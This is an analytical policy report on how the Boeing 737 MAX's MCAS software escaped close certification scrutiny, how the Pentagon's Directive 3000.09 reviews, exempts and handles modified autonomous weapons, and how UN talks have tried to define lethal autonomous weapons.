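One exception concerned cockpit alerts. Since 1982, new airliners have commonly had a central system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. In June 2012 Boeing staff noted that the 737's alerts would not meet the current rule. They planned to argue that compliance was impractical, and wanted finance staff to advise on "how to structure our cost story". They also worried that a modern system would require more training for pilots of older 737s. The FAA accepted the argument, and the 737 remained the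 only airliner in Boeing's range without such a system. The House committee reports that some experts think a central alerting system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both MAX crashes.

The 737's rudder cable shows how long a design can go without meeting a requirement. In 1997, when reviewing the generation before the MAX, the FAA wrote that it would expect a newly certified aircraft to have better protection against fragments from a bursting engine. The MAX was also a derivative, and FAA managers accepted its cable against the advice of at least 18 of the agency's officials.

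### What MCAS did

The MAX's larger engines would not fit under the 737's low wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This made the nose more likely to rise when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In one test manoeuvre, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, although the rules require a smooth response.

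Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, then turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes its purpose as keeping the handling consistent with earlier 737s. Boeing was therefore using new automation to preserve the similarity its approval and training plans relied on.

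Boeing had already used a version of MCAS on the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker derived from its 767 airliner. But the tanker's version had safeguards that the MAX lacked.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as certified |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One at a time |
| Stabiliser movement | Once per activation | Could repeat |
| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the control column | Follow the emergency procedure for a runaway stabiliser |

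The MAX's version of MCAS also became more powerful during development. At first it could activate only at high speed, in conditions rare on passenger flights, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

### "An addition to Speed Trim"

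Earlier 737s had a function called Speed Trim, which, like MCAS, moves the stabiliser automatically. In May 2013 Boeing employees discussed whether to present MCAS as part of Speed Trim. The entry in Boeing's tracking system began with the complaint that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because manuals and training have to change.

An email of 7 June recorded the group's conclusion that if Boeing were to "emphasize MCAS is a new function", "there may be greater certification and training impact". Staff would keep using the name MCAS internally, but "externally we would communicate it as an addition to Speed Trim". An authorised representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf, agreed to the plan when consulted.

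Boeing told the House committee in September 2020 that it had never hidden MCAS. It said its employees had repeatedly mentioned the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had called it new. Boeing also pointed out that the group's manager had agreed to keep the name. The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed MCAS, that the software is technically part of the Speed Trim system and that no senior officials attended the meeting. But it notes that the manager also seems to have approved the external description, and that Boeing's chief executive was still calling MCAS an extension of Speed Trim after the crashes.

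The email is unusually direct evidence of why a manufacturer would want to link new automation to old. It is weaker evidence that the description changed the outcome, since the FAA knew that MCAS existed. The committee quotes better evidence of that from the Transportation Department's inspector general, who found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions, and that FAA engineers therefore did not examine it in detail.

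The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that MCAS should have counted as a novelty because it differed so much from the tanker's version. If FAA specialists had fully understood it, they would probably have required an issue paper, a document that sets out a certification problem and how to resolve it. The reviewers believed that such a paper would have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose. The MAX programme produced 88 issue papers, none specifically about MCAS.

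### Why the safety review missed the danger

Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly counteract MCAS if it activated by mistake, so it did not rate such a failure as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in internal documents, along with a typical reaction time of about four seconds, but never told the FAA.

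Boeing's engineers raised the right questions about MCAS. In December 2015, one asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the sensor's reading was wrong, and a colleague answered, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. The same month, an engineer wrote that a pilot could counter repeated activations and still end up with the stabiliser far out of position, but did not consider this a safety issue.

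The changed product rule made the angle-of-attack sensors easier to overlook. Boeing had kept them from the previous 737, and nothing in the new design affected them, so they did not count as an affected area. But the sensors could affect MCAS. On the older aircraft, a false reading could trigger misleading warnings, while on the MAX it could also push the nose down. The House committee cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 damaged sensors on US aircraft since the early 1990s. The sensors' long service record showed how often they failed, but not how dangerous a failure would be once software acted on the false reading.

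The FAA had also delegated much of the review to Boeing. By November 2016 Boeing was responsible for 79 of the 91 certification plans. The FAA had meant to approve the safety analysis of the stabiliser itself, but in December it delegated that approval to Boeing. A month later it rejected the analysis of the flight control computer because of errors, and left Boeing to approve the corrected version. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, several certification documents were never updated to describe the more powerful MCAS.

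The reviewers found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing was short of experienced specialists and knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. They also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made decisions for the FAA. They did not object to delegating work to manufacturers, which most aviation authorities do, or to the extent of the delegation.

### Pilot training and the crashes

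Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX after at most 16 hours of training, without a simulator. On the morning of 30 March 2016, the programme's leaders approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful. About three hours later, the 737's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training materials. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

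Because of the omission, the FAA board responsible for pilot training could not properly assess what pilots needed to learn. Indonesian investigators later pointed out that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its movements for those of Speed Trim. MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than Speed Trim did.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A mechanic had just installed the sensor, a refurbished part from an older 737. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely, but the captain did not mention this step in the maintenance log. The next day the same aircraft took off with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

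On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading activated MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later. It let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors.

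### Was the rule to blame?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. The process worked for individual changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, interactions between systems or the demands on pilots. FAA guidance on when a change needs a new certificate focused on large structural changes and left out software and the role of the crew. An automated function that took over part of the pilots' control could therefore never count as a "substantial" change, however much it altered their work.

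The reviewers recommended assuming that a change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise. They also wanted the FAA to examine the areas that affect a change, which would have included the sensors. And they asked for criteria, which did not yet exist, for deciding when a design is too old to support modern safety improvements.

Part of the problem was the rule's wording. When Boeing applied, the rule referred to the "changed product", which the FAA replaced with "change and areas affected by the change" in December 2012. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the rule was never intended to require a new evaluation of the whole product, and that the new wording matched existing practice. The reviewers, however, thought the rule was designed to start from the whole aircraft.

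A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary doubted that it mattered much whether the MAX was approved as a new design or as a change to an old one. It reported that a wide range of experts consistently said a new type certificate would not have led to closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that that view was "utterly incorrect", because a new certificate would have required modern alerts.

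Each side is right about a different part of the aircraft. A new certificate would have ruled out the easy exception for alerts, but it would not by itself have corrected Boeing's assumption about how fast pilots react, which made a single sensor seem acceptable. Boeing's 787 was a new design, and the FAA still had to ground it in 2013 after two battery incidents. Investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment was incomplete and that the FAA had failed to notice. However, a new aircraft with longer landing gear might not have needed MCAS at all.

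There are good reasons to build on a proven design. Decades of flights by thousands of 737s had exposed faults that no test programme would have found. Pilots who fly two versions in the same week are less likely to make mistakes if the cockpits work alike. And if every new engine required a new certificate, airlines would probably keep older, less efficient aircraft longer, as utilities kept their exempt boilers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review credits the FAA's certification process with a major part in an exemplary safety record, which included only one passenger death on US airlines in more than ten years. These arguments are strongest for parts that stay the same and do the same job. They did not apply to MCAS, which was new to airliners, or to a sensor that now had a more dangerous role.

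### The 2020 certification law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information about an airliner, including the workings and possible failures of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the pilots. This duty applies even if the manufacturer describes the system as an addition to an older one. The law also gives the FAA more control over the company employees who act on the agency's behalf. Before delegating the review of a critical design feature, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

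Congress also barred the FAA from certifying any airliner without a modern alerting system after two years, even if it was a derivative of an older design. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by then. In December 2022 Congress exempted aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for certification before the original law passed. In return, Boeing had to add another source of angle-of-attack data to the MAX and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

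The law required the FAA to start revising the process under the changed product rule so that it evaluates changes in the context of the whole aircraft, and to define the key terms. In August 2026, the opening paragraph of the rule in the eCFR still covered only the change and the areas affected by it.

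## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Since November 2012, the US Department of Defense has had a policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), does not ban these weapons, but it requires top Pentagon officials to approve some of them before development and again before fielding. Others go through only the ordinary procedures for buying weapons. The department replaced the directive in January 2023 with a second version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). In June 2026, President Trump ordered a further rewrite.

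Under the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that becomes autonomous counts as new even if its manual version has been in service for decades. A weapons developer would therefore gain little by describing the change as an addition to an older function, as Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders. The directive is much more lenient toward defensive systems. Its main exemption covers machines that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. US forces had used such machines since about 1980.

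### What makes a weapon autonomous

Under the 2023 version, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning an operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to attack only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected.

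A pilot who picks out a ship and fires a homing missile at it is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the pilot instead launches the missile into an area of sea and its software picks the ship, the weapon is autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and identify possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the classification depends on the operator's role rather than the sophistication of the technology. A radar-guided gun from 1980 that follows simple rules can therefore be autonomous, while a drone with a modern neural network can be semi-autonomous.

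The boundary is least clear for groups of targets. The 2023 version gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group and excludes general classes, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking the group that the brigade selected, and therefore whether the swarm needs senior review.

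Classification also depends on what the military intends. The Altius drones made by Anduril, a US defence company, can recognise and track targets by themselves, and according to Just Security they could count as autonomous by some measures. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to attack each target. On that account, the drones operate as semi-autonomous weapons.

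Every weapon under the directive, whether or not it needs senior review, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this can mean that people decide when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually. A Pentagon official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 version does not require a human in the loop, and it sets out how officials can approve weapons that select their own targets.

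### Senior review and its exemptions

Three officials must approve a weapon that needs senior review before its formal development begins: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Formal development begins fairly late, after the preliminary design review in most smaller programmes, so engineers may have done a lot of work before the first decision.

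At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area that commanders intend, or stop or request an operator's input. The officials also need test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look at the results of realistic tests, operator training and a full legal review. They also check that programmers can change the software fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

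The table shows which uses need senior review under each version.

| Intended use | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt | Exempt if they have no mode intended to be autonomous |
| Supervised defence of staffed sites and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks | Exempt, unless the weapon selects people as targets | Exempt against materiel |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Senior review | Exempt against materiel |
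| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some jamming | Exempt against materiel | Exempt against materiel |
| Other autonomous weapons | Senior review | Senior review |

Materiel means military equipment, as opposed to people. The 2023 version of the directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary for the term, which covers ships, tanks and aircraft. A weapon that destroys a crewed aircraft can therefore qualify for an exemption even though the attack will probably kill the crew.

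Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The directive's 2023 version also says Pentagon acquisition rules must require a record of why a weapon needs no senior review, once before formal development and again before fielding. An exemption under the EU AI Act leaves no comparable record, because nobody has to register an exempt system.

### Weapons already in service

Neither version of the directive has an explicit rule for weapons already in service, such as a cut-off date or an end date. Most of these weapons avoid review because officials must approve a weapon before development and again before fielding, and a gun installed on a ship in 1985 is long past both stages. The directive has no procedure for reviewing a weapon after it is fielded.

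The exempt categories also fit weapons that were common in 2012. Homing missiles, including those that find their target only after launch, count as semi-autonomous if operators follow tactics that make it likely that the missile will detect only the targets they selected. The exemption for supervised defence covers systems such as Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried since 1980, and the Patriot air defence system, which dates from the same decade. An anti-ship missile can arrive within seconds of being detected, too quickly for an operator to approve each shot. The directive names none of these systems, but its drafters very likely had them in mind.

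This exemption differs from ordinary grandfathering because it depends on a weapon's use rather than its age. A defensive gun designed in 2027 gets the same exemption as one from 1980, so incumbents have no advantage over newcomers. The number of exempt weapons also won't necessarily shrink as old ones wear out.

Conversely, age does not exempt a weapon if its type requires senior review. Israel has had the Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radars, since the early 1990s. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. If the US Army had decided to develop its own version in 2013, it would have needed senior review, because the Harpy attacks rather than defends. The Harpy's twenty years of service might have provided useful evidence, but would not have removed the need for review under the directive.

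The directive may leave a gap for any autonomous weapon that was already in service in 2012 and did not fit an exempt category. US forces could probably keep such a weapon without senior review until someone modified it or gave it a new use, because the directive requires approval before fielding and sets no later deadline for weapons already in the field. The 2023 version could also be read as covering such a weapon, since it lists weapons "not previously reviewed and approved" among those that need senior review. It is not publicly known whether US forces had one.

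Other parts of the directive apply to old weapons immediately, because the directive covers the use of weapons as well as their development. Commanders must follow the laws of war and use each weapon in line with its testing and its operators' training. They also may not use or modify a weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval. MiFID II likewise imposed its continuing duties on old trading algorithms from the first day.

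The directive does not cover mines, cyber tools or unarmed drones, although many mines explode without an operator deciding at the time to set them off.

### The 2023 change test

The directive's 2012 version required new tests after a change and barred commanders from modifying weapons for uses outside the exempt categories. It did not explain when a modified version of an approved weapon needed another senior review. The 2023 version lists five aspects to compare between the modified weapon and the approved one.

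| Aspect | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | The drone recognises ships from images instead of radar signals |
| Missions | The drone escorts a convoy instead of hunting warships |
| Operating environment | The drone searches a busy shipping lane |
| Targets | The drone also attacks supply ships |
| Expected countermeasures | The enemy is likely to use decoys that imitate the radar |

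The modified drone needs a new senior review if it differs so much in one of these respects that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The officials then have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding.

Each new version is compared with what the officials approved, not with the version before it. This avoids the predicate creep that can occur with US medical devices, where each infusion pump only has to resemble the previous one. If the Navy makes five small changes to the drone's software, the fifth version still has to fit within the original approval. A version that falls outside that approval can become the new standard only after its own full review.

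The test is stricter when officials write narrower approvals. If they approved the drone for "maritime targets", the Navy could add supply ships to its targets without another review, but not if they approved it for one class of warship. The directive does not define "substantially". A working group of Pentagon officials can advise whether a weapon needs review, but only when the responsible service or agency asks. A programme manager who wrongly considers a change minor might never consult it.

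Smaller updates need only new tests. Changes made after a weapon's initial operational testing must be tested again to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. This approach resembles the rule for trading algorithms and avoids much of the problem with the coal plant rules, which discouraged improvements. Because the Pentagon wants updates to be quick, testers must also confirm that programmers can rapidly adapt AI software to new data.

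The five aspects apply to modified versions. If the enemy introduces decoys and the Navy leaves its drone as it is, the directive does not clearly require another senior review. But the Navy has to monitor such changes and carry out more tests if the drone might now attack the wrong ship.

The standard for modifying exempt weapons is much looser. A modified weapon that never had a senior review needs one only if its use falls outside the exempt categories. The Army could replace the simple rules in a base-defence gun with a neural network, which would count as a substantial change of algorithm in an approved weapon. If the gun still defended the base against rockets under supervision, it would need tests but no senior review. An exempt design can therefore become far more complex than the systems of the 1980s without senior officials ever examining it.

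A manual weapon modified to add autonomy needs senior review unless its use is exempt, because the 2023 version counts modifications of "an existing non-autonomous weapon system" among the weapons without previous approval. The weapon's record from when people chose its targets does not replace that review.

The review can still come when a weapon is almost finished. A company can develop a drone that finds, identifies and ranks targets, then waits for an operator to press a button. That drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Letting it attack without the button press may take little further engineering, but it makes the drone autonomous. Only then would officials decide whether to allow its "formal development".

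New software can also change the role of an old weapon without altering the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that targeting software that commands drones and missiles should count as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without an operator. Suppose the Army connects a 2005 missile to a program that chooses targets and orders the launch. The missile still only flies to the target it receives, but no operator has selected that target. Together, the missile and program appear to meet the existing definition of an autonomous weapon, although an official who looked only at the missile would see an unchanged semi-autonomous weapon.

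### From base defence to firing at people

Suppose the Army installs an automatic gun at an overseas base to shoot down rockets and drones. An operator watches a screen and can stop the gun at any time. The gun is autonomous because it selects and fires at targets without waiting for the operator. It still needs no senior review under either version of the directive, because it is supervised and defends a staffed site against attacks that leave little time to react. A gun protecting an unstaffed ammunition depot would not qualify for this exemption.

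The Navy then mounts the gun on an uncrewed patrol vessel to protect it from missiles and explosive boats, with an operator supervising by radio. This use does not need senior review under the 2023 version of the directive. It did under the 2012 version, because that version's exemption for vehicles and vessels covered only those with crews.

The newer exemption, for uncrewed vessels, is broader in one respect than the one for crewed ships. A gun on a crewed ship is exempt only for local defence against sudden or massed attacks. The newer exemption requires supervision and materiel targets but does not mention local defence or the type of attack. Read literally, it might allow a gun to fire at a boat some distance away that seemed to be preparing an attack. The drafters may have assumed that the same limits applied.

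Enemy jamming could also cut the radio link. A weapon is operator-supervised only if its design lets operators intervene. If the Navy intends the gun to keep choosing targets after it loses contact, the exemption is doubtful, and the Navy would be safer requesting a review.

Finally, the Navy wants the gun to fire automatically at people who try to board the vessel. Both versions of the directive require senior review of this change before formal development and again before fielding. The gun's record against missiles does not exempt it. A commander could not avoid the review by leaving the software unchanged and switching the gun to a setting that fires at people, because the directive also forbids unapproved uses outside the exempt categories.

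If an operator selected each boarder before the gun fired, that function would be semi-autonomous. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons excludes those that also have an autonomous mode, as the gun would still have against missiles. But that autonomous mode has its own exemption, so the gun probably needs no senior review. The directive does not explicitly address a weapon whose two modes are exempt for different reasons.

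If the officials approve automatic fire against boarders on the open sea, the Navy cannot assume that it may use the gun the same way in a crowded port, where fishermen or harbour workers might come close to the vessel. A version modified for ports would need another review unless the first approval already covered port use.

### Whether the 2023 version eased approval

The Pentagon presented the 2023 version as an update to an established policy. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the directive's core "remains unchanged", and the Pentagon revised it because of new technology, changes in the department's structure and a different security environment. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the directive, also described the revision mainly as a clarification.

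Critics of autonomous weapons were less reassured. Michael Klare, a defence analyst who writes for the Arms Control Association's journal, thought the new version seemed designed to make such weapons easier to field. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty to restrict them, considered the revised policy inadequate.

The two texts partly support both views. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles makes approval easier, and it matters more as the Pentagon buys more of these vehicles. The 2023 version also drops a 2012 rule that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be designed not to select new targets if they lose contact with their operators.

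Other changes made the policy stricter or at least clearer. The main ones are the change test and the statement that a target group cannot be a general class. Weapons must now keep their attacks within an intended area as well as an intended time. The 2023 version also replaces "human operator" with "operator", but this changes little because it defines an operator as a person.

Clearer procedures alone can speed up approval. A company may avoid autonomous weapons if it doesn't know what evidence officials want, and a list of requirements lets it plan. Horowitz could therefore be right that the revision mostly clarified the policy, and Klare could also be right that it would help get more autonomous weapons into service.

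Both versions also let the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version expressly excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 version leaves out that exclusion, but another provision still requires legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

### What the Pentagon keeps secret

Nobody outside the government can test these arguments against actual decisions. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review process for "any particular weapon system". Campaigners had received much the same answer in January 2023, when they asked how the Pentagon had used the process. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, contrasted this with a much clearer statement from 2019.

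The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons or has already done so. Just Security found no reports that the US military had authorised any fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, but no official denial either. This could mean that few weapons needed review, that officials approved several in secret, or that developers kept an operator in their designs to avoid review.

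Researchers used the FDA's public records to trace chains of predicates and compare recall rates. But the public does not know how many weapons reviews there have been, how long they took or how often officials refused approval, so outsiders cannot measure whether a weapon with a close predecessor gets through review faster. They also cannot apply the change test themselves without knowing the scope of earlier approvals.

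Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because if the Pentagon disclosed which countermeasures a weapon could handle, an enemy would learn which ones might work. That reason is weaker for a yearly total of reviews and refusals.

### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. It specifies no changes to the exemptions or the change test.

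The deadline was 3 September. By early December there was no sign of a public text, so the January 2023 version is the latest public one. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a new version without publishing it.

Yearly reviews could make the status of earlier approvals more important. Under the 2023 version, a weapon can rely on a previous review "in accordance with this directive". That version cancelled the 2012 one but has no clause on approvals made under it. Those approvals probably remain valid, since the 2023 version is a reissue of the same directive. If the Pentagon changes the requirements often, it will need to decide whether a weapon approved in 2024 must meet the 2027 requirements, a question the directive has so far left open.

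Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the pace of the rewrite. In a letter of 12 June to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on US troops, allies or civilians. He asked for answers to six questions by 26 June. These included how the new version would prevent friendly fire, whether the Pentagon had studied the risk that adversaries might provoke incidents to turn host countries against US bases, and whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

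Congress already has some access to this information. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. A law for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029.

The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Pentagon to notify congressional committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver under the directive. The notification must describe the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration. The same duty applies under "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by replacing the current text. Neither the directive nor Congress limits how long a waiver can last, but members of Congress can now ask why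 an urgent exception is still in force years later. The notifications go to the committees rather than the public, and the Pentagon can put sensitive details in a classified annex.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would go further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill, which the committee finished on 10 June, would write the 2023 review process into law. The Pentagon could then no longer abolish senior review just by rewriting the directive. The bill would also create a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could show whether exempt weapons are as safe as the Pentagon assumes in exempting them. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges lawmakers to include robust safeguards in the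 final law.

The committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request for that year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

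## Air defence systems as precedent in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's directive exempts supervised local air defence systems from senior review. Governments meeting in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 but have not settled whether an international rule would cover these systems. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group works by consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block a text.

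The older weapons at issue include Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis, which has controlled air defence missiles on US Navy ships since 1983. Each has a mode in which the computer picks out an incoming threat and fires unless an operator stops it. A treaty would cover these modes if it defined autonomous weapons by what they do, but not if it defined them as a future technology. *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, makes the general point that the definition affects which types of system a treaty will allow.

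The CCW has previously set rules for existing weapons based on when they were made. Its 1996 protocol on mines required anti-personnel mines made after 1 January 1997 to contain enough metal for ordinary detectors to find them. Soldiers had to attach metal to older mines before laying them. A country that could not comply with these requirements immediately could delay compliance for up to nine years after the protocol took effect. In the talks on autonomous weapons, governments have mostly argued about definitions rather than cutoff dates.

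### Definitions that leave old weapons out

France told the 2016 expert meeting that lethal autonomous weapons were future systems that did not yet exist, and that weapons under human supervision did not belong in the category. A treaty based on that definition could not affect any weapon already in service. The United Kingdom's definition also excluded existing weapons such as the Phalanx gun, because its military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction". In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised this definition for differing from those of other governments.

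According to *So just what is a killer robot*, the most common definition of autonomous weapons comes from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive. That definition depends on what a weapon does, so it includes Phalanx.

Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted a broad definition of autonomous weapons that included some existing weapons. The ICRC argued in 2016 that diplomats could then study real weapons and work out why people found some of them acceptable. Switzerland proposed a working definition based on machines wholly or partly taking over tasks that the laws of war regulate.

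The group's mandate has helped those who want to exclude old weapons. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* quotes the mandate as concerning "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems", and a government can argue that a radar-guided gun from 1980 is not an emerging technology. But the mandate does not limit the group to weapons that nobody has built yet, and the past year's drafts define the weapons by function.

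### The 2026 draft

The December 2025 draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon could meet this description even if a person had set its target parameters or used it only against objects. Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis would seem to qualify in their automatic modes. The draft had no cut-off date, but it allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later.

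Of the weapons it covered, the draft prohibited only those that could not comply with the laws of war, and it recommended safeguards for the rest. Several of these safeguards roughly match how navies already use a gun such as Phalanx.

| Safeguard in the December 2025 draft | Likely effect on a ship's defensive gun |
|---|---|
| Limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Small, because the gun has a short range and fires at incoming threats |
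| Be able to deactivate the weapon in time | Small, because the crew can switch it off |
| Keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects | Small at sea, larger near civilian air traffic |
| Review modifications that significantly affect targeting or expected effects | A new review if the navy replaces the software that classifies targets |

The last safeguard is a change test for modifications of "existing" lethal autonomous weapons, so the drafters evidently thought that some such weapons were already in use. The test is broader than the Pentagon's because it would also cover a base-defence gun that never had a senior review. But it is weaker because states "should" carry out the review and would not be required to.

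At the start of the group's March session, WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, counted over 40 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the draft text. By the end of the session, it counted over 70.

By August 2026 the draft had a new sentence excluding weapons that attack a specific target or group of targets that a person has determined. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the talks, records how delegations argued over it on 31 August. Germany mentioned concerns that excluding systems such as fire-and-forget missiles, which home in on a target without further guidance, could make the definition too narrow. Ireland called the sentence a loophole, because an operator's judgment about a target becomes less reliable the longer and further the weapon flies. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion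 to the time and circumstances of the attack. New Zealand preferred no exclusion but would accept a narrow one because other states considered it important.

Much of the argument was about where to put the word "specific". Bangladesh explained that a "specific group of targets" might let a weapon choose individual targets within a broad category, whereas in a "group of specific targets" a person has determined each one. The wording of the Pentagon's directive creates the same difficulty when the targets are scattered tanks.

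The exclusion would have protected old homing missiles much better than old air defences. A pilot who fires a homing missile at a particular ship has determined the target, but a frigate crew that switches Phalanx to automatic has not, because the missile it will shoot at may not have been launched yet. Air defences like Phalanx, the most familiar autonomous weapons in service, would therefore have stayed within the definition despite the exclusion.

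The group adopted its report on 4 September. Paragraph 25, as quoted in lawyer Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), covers weapons and technology that work together and can find, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without an operator intervening. The reference to loss of life is close to what South Korea had suggested that week. Panama had opposed such a limit because the laws of war also protect civilians from injury and protect civilian property.

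Paragraph 25 is better read as covering all three systems when they operate automatically, although it names none of them. Its wording refers to what a weapon is capable of. Phalanx can shoot at crewed aircraft as well as missiles, and Patriot has killed aircrew. A navy would therefore have a weak argument that Phalanx falls outside the wording because destroying a missile kills nobody. An operator who could have stopped the gun and did nothing has not intervened in any ordinary sense, though a navy could argue that watching the screen counts as intervening.

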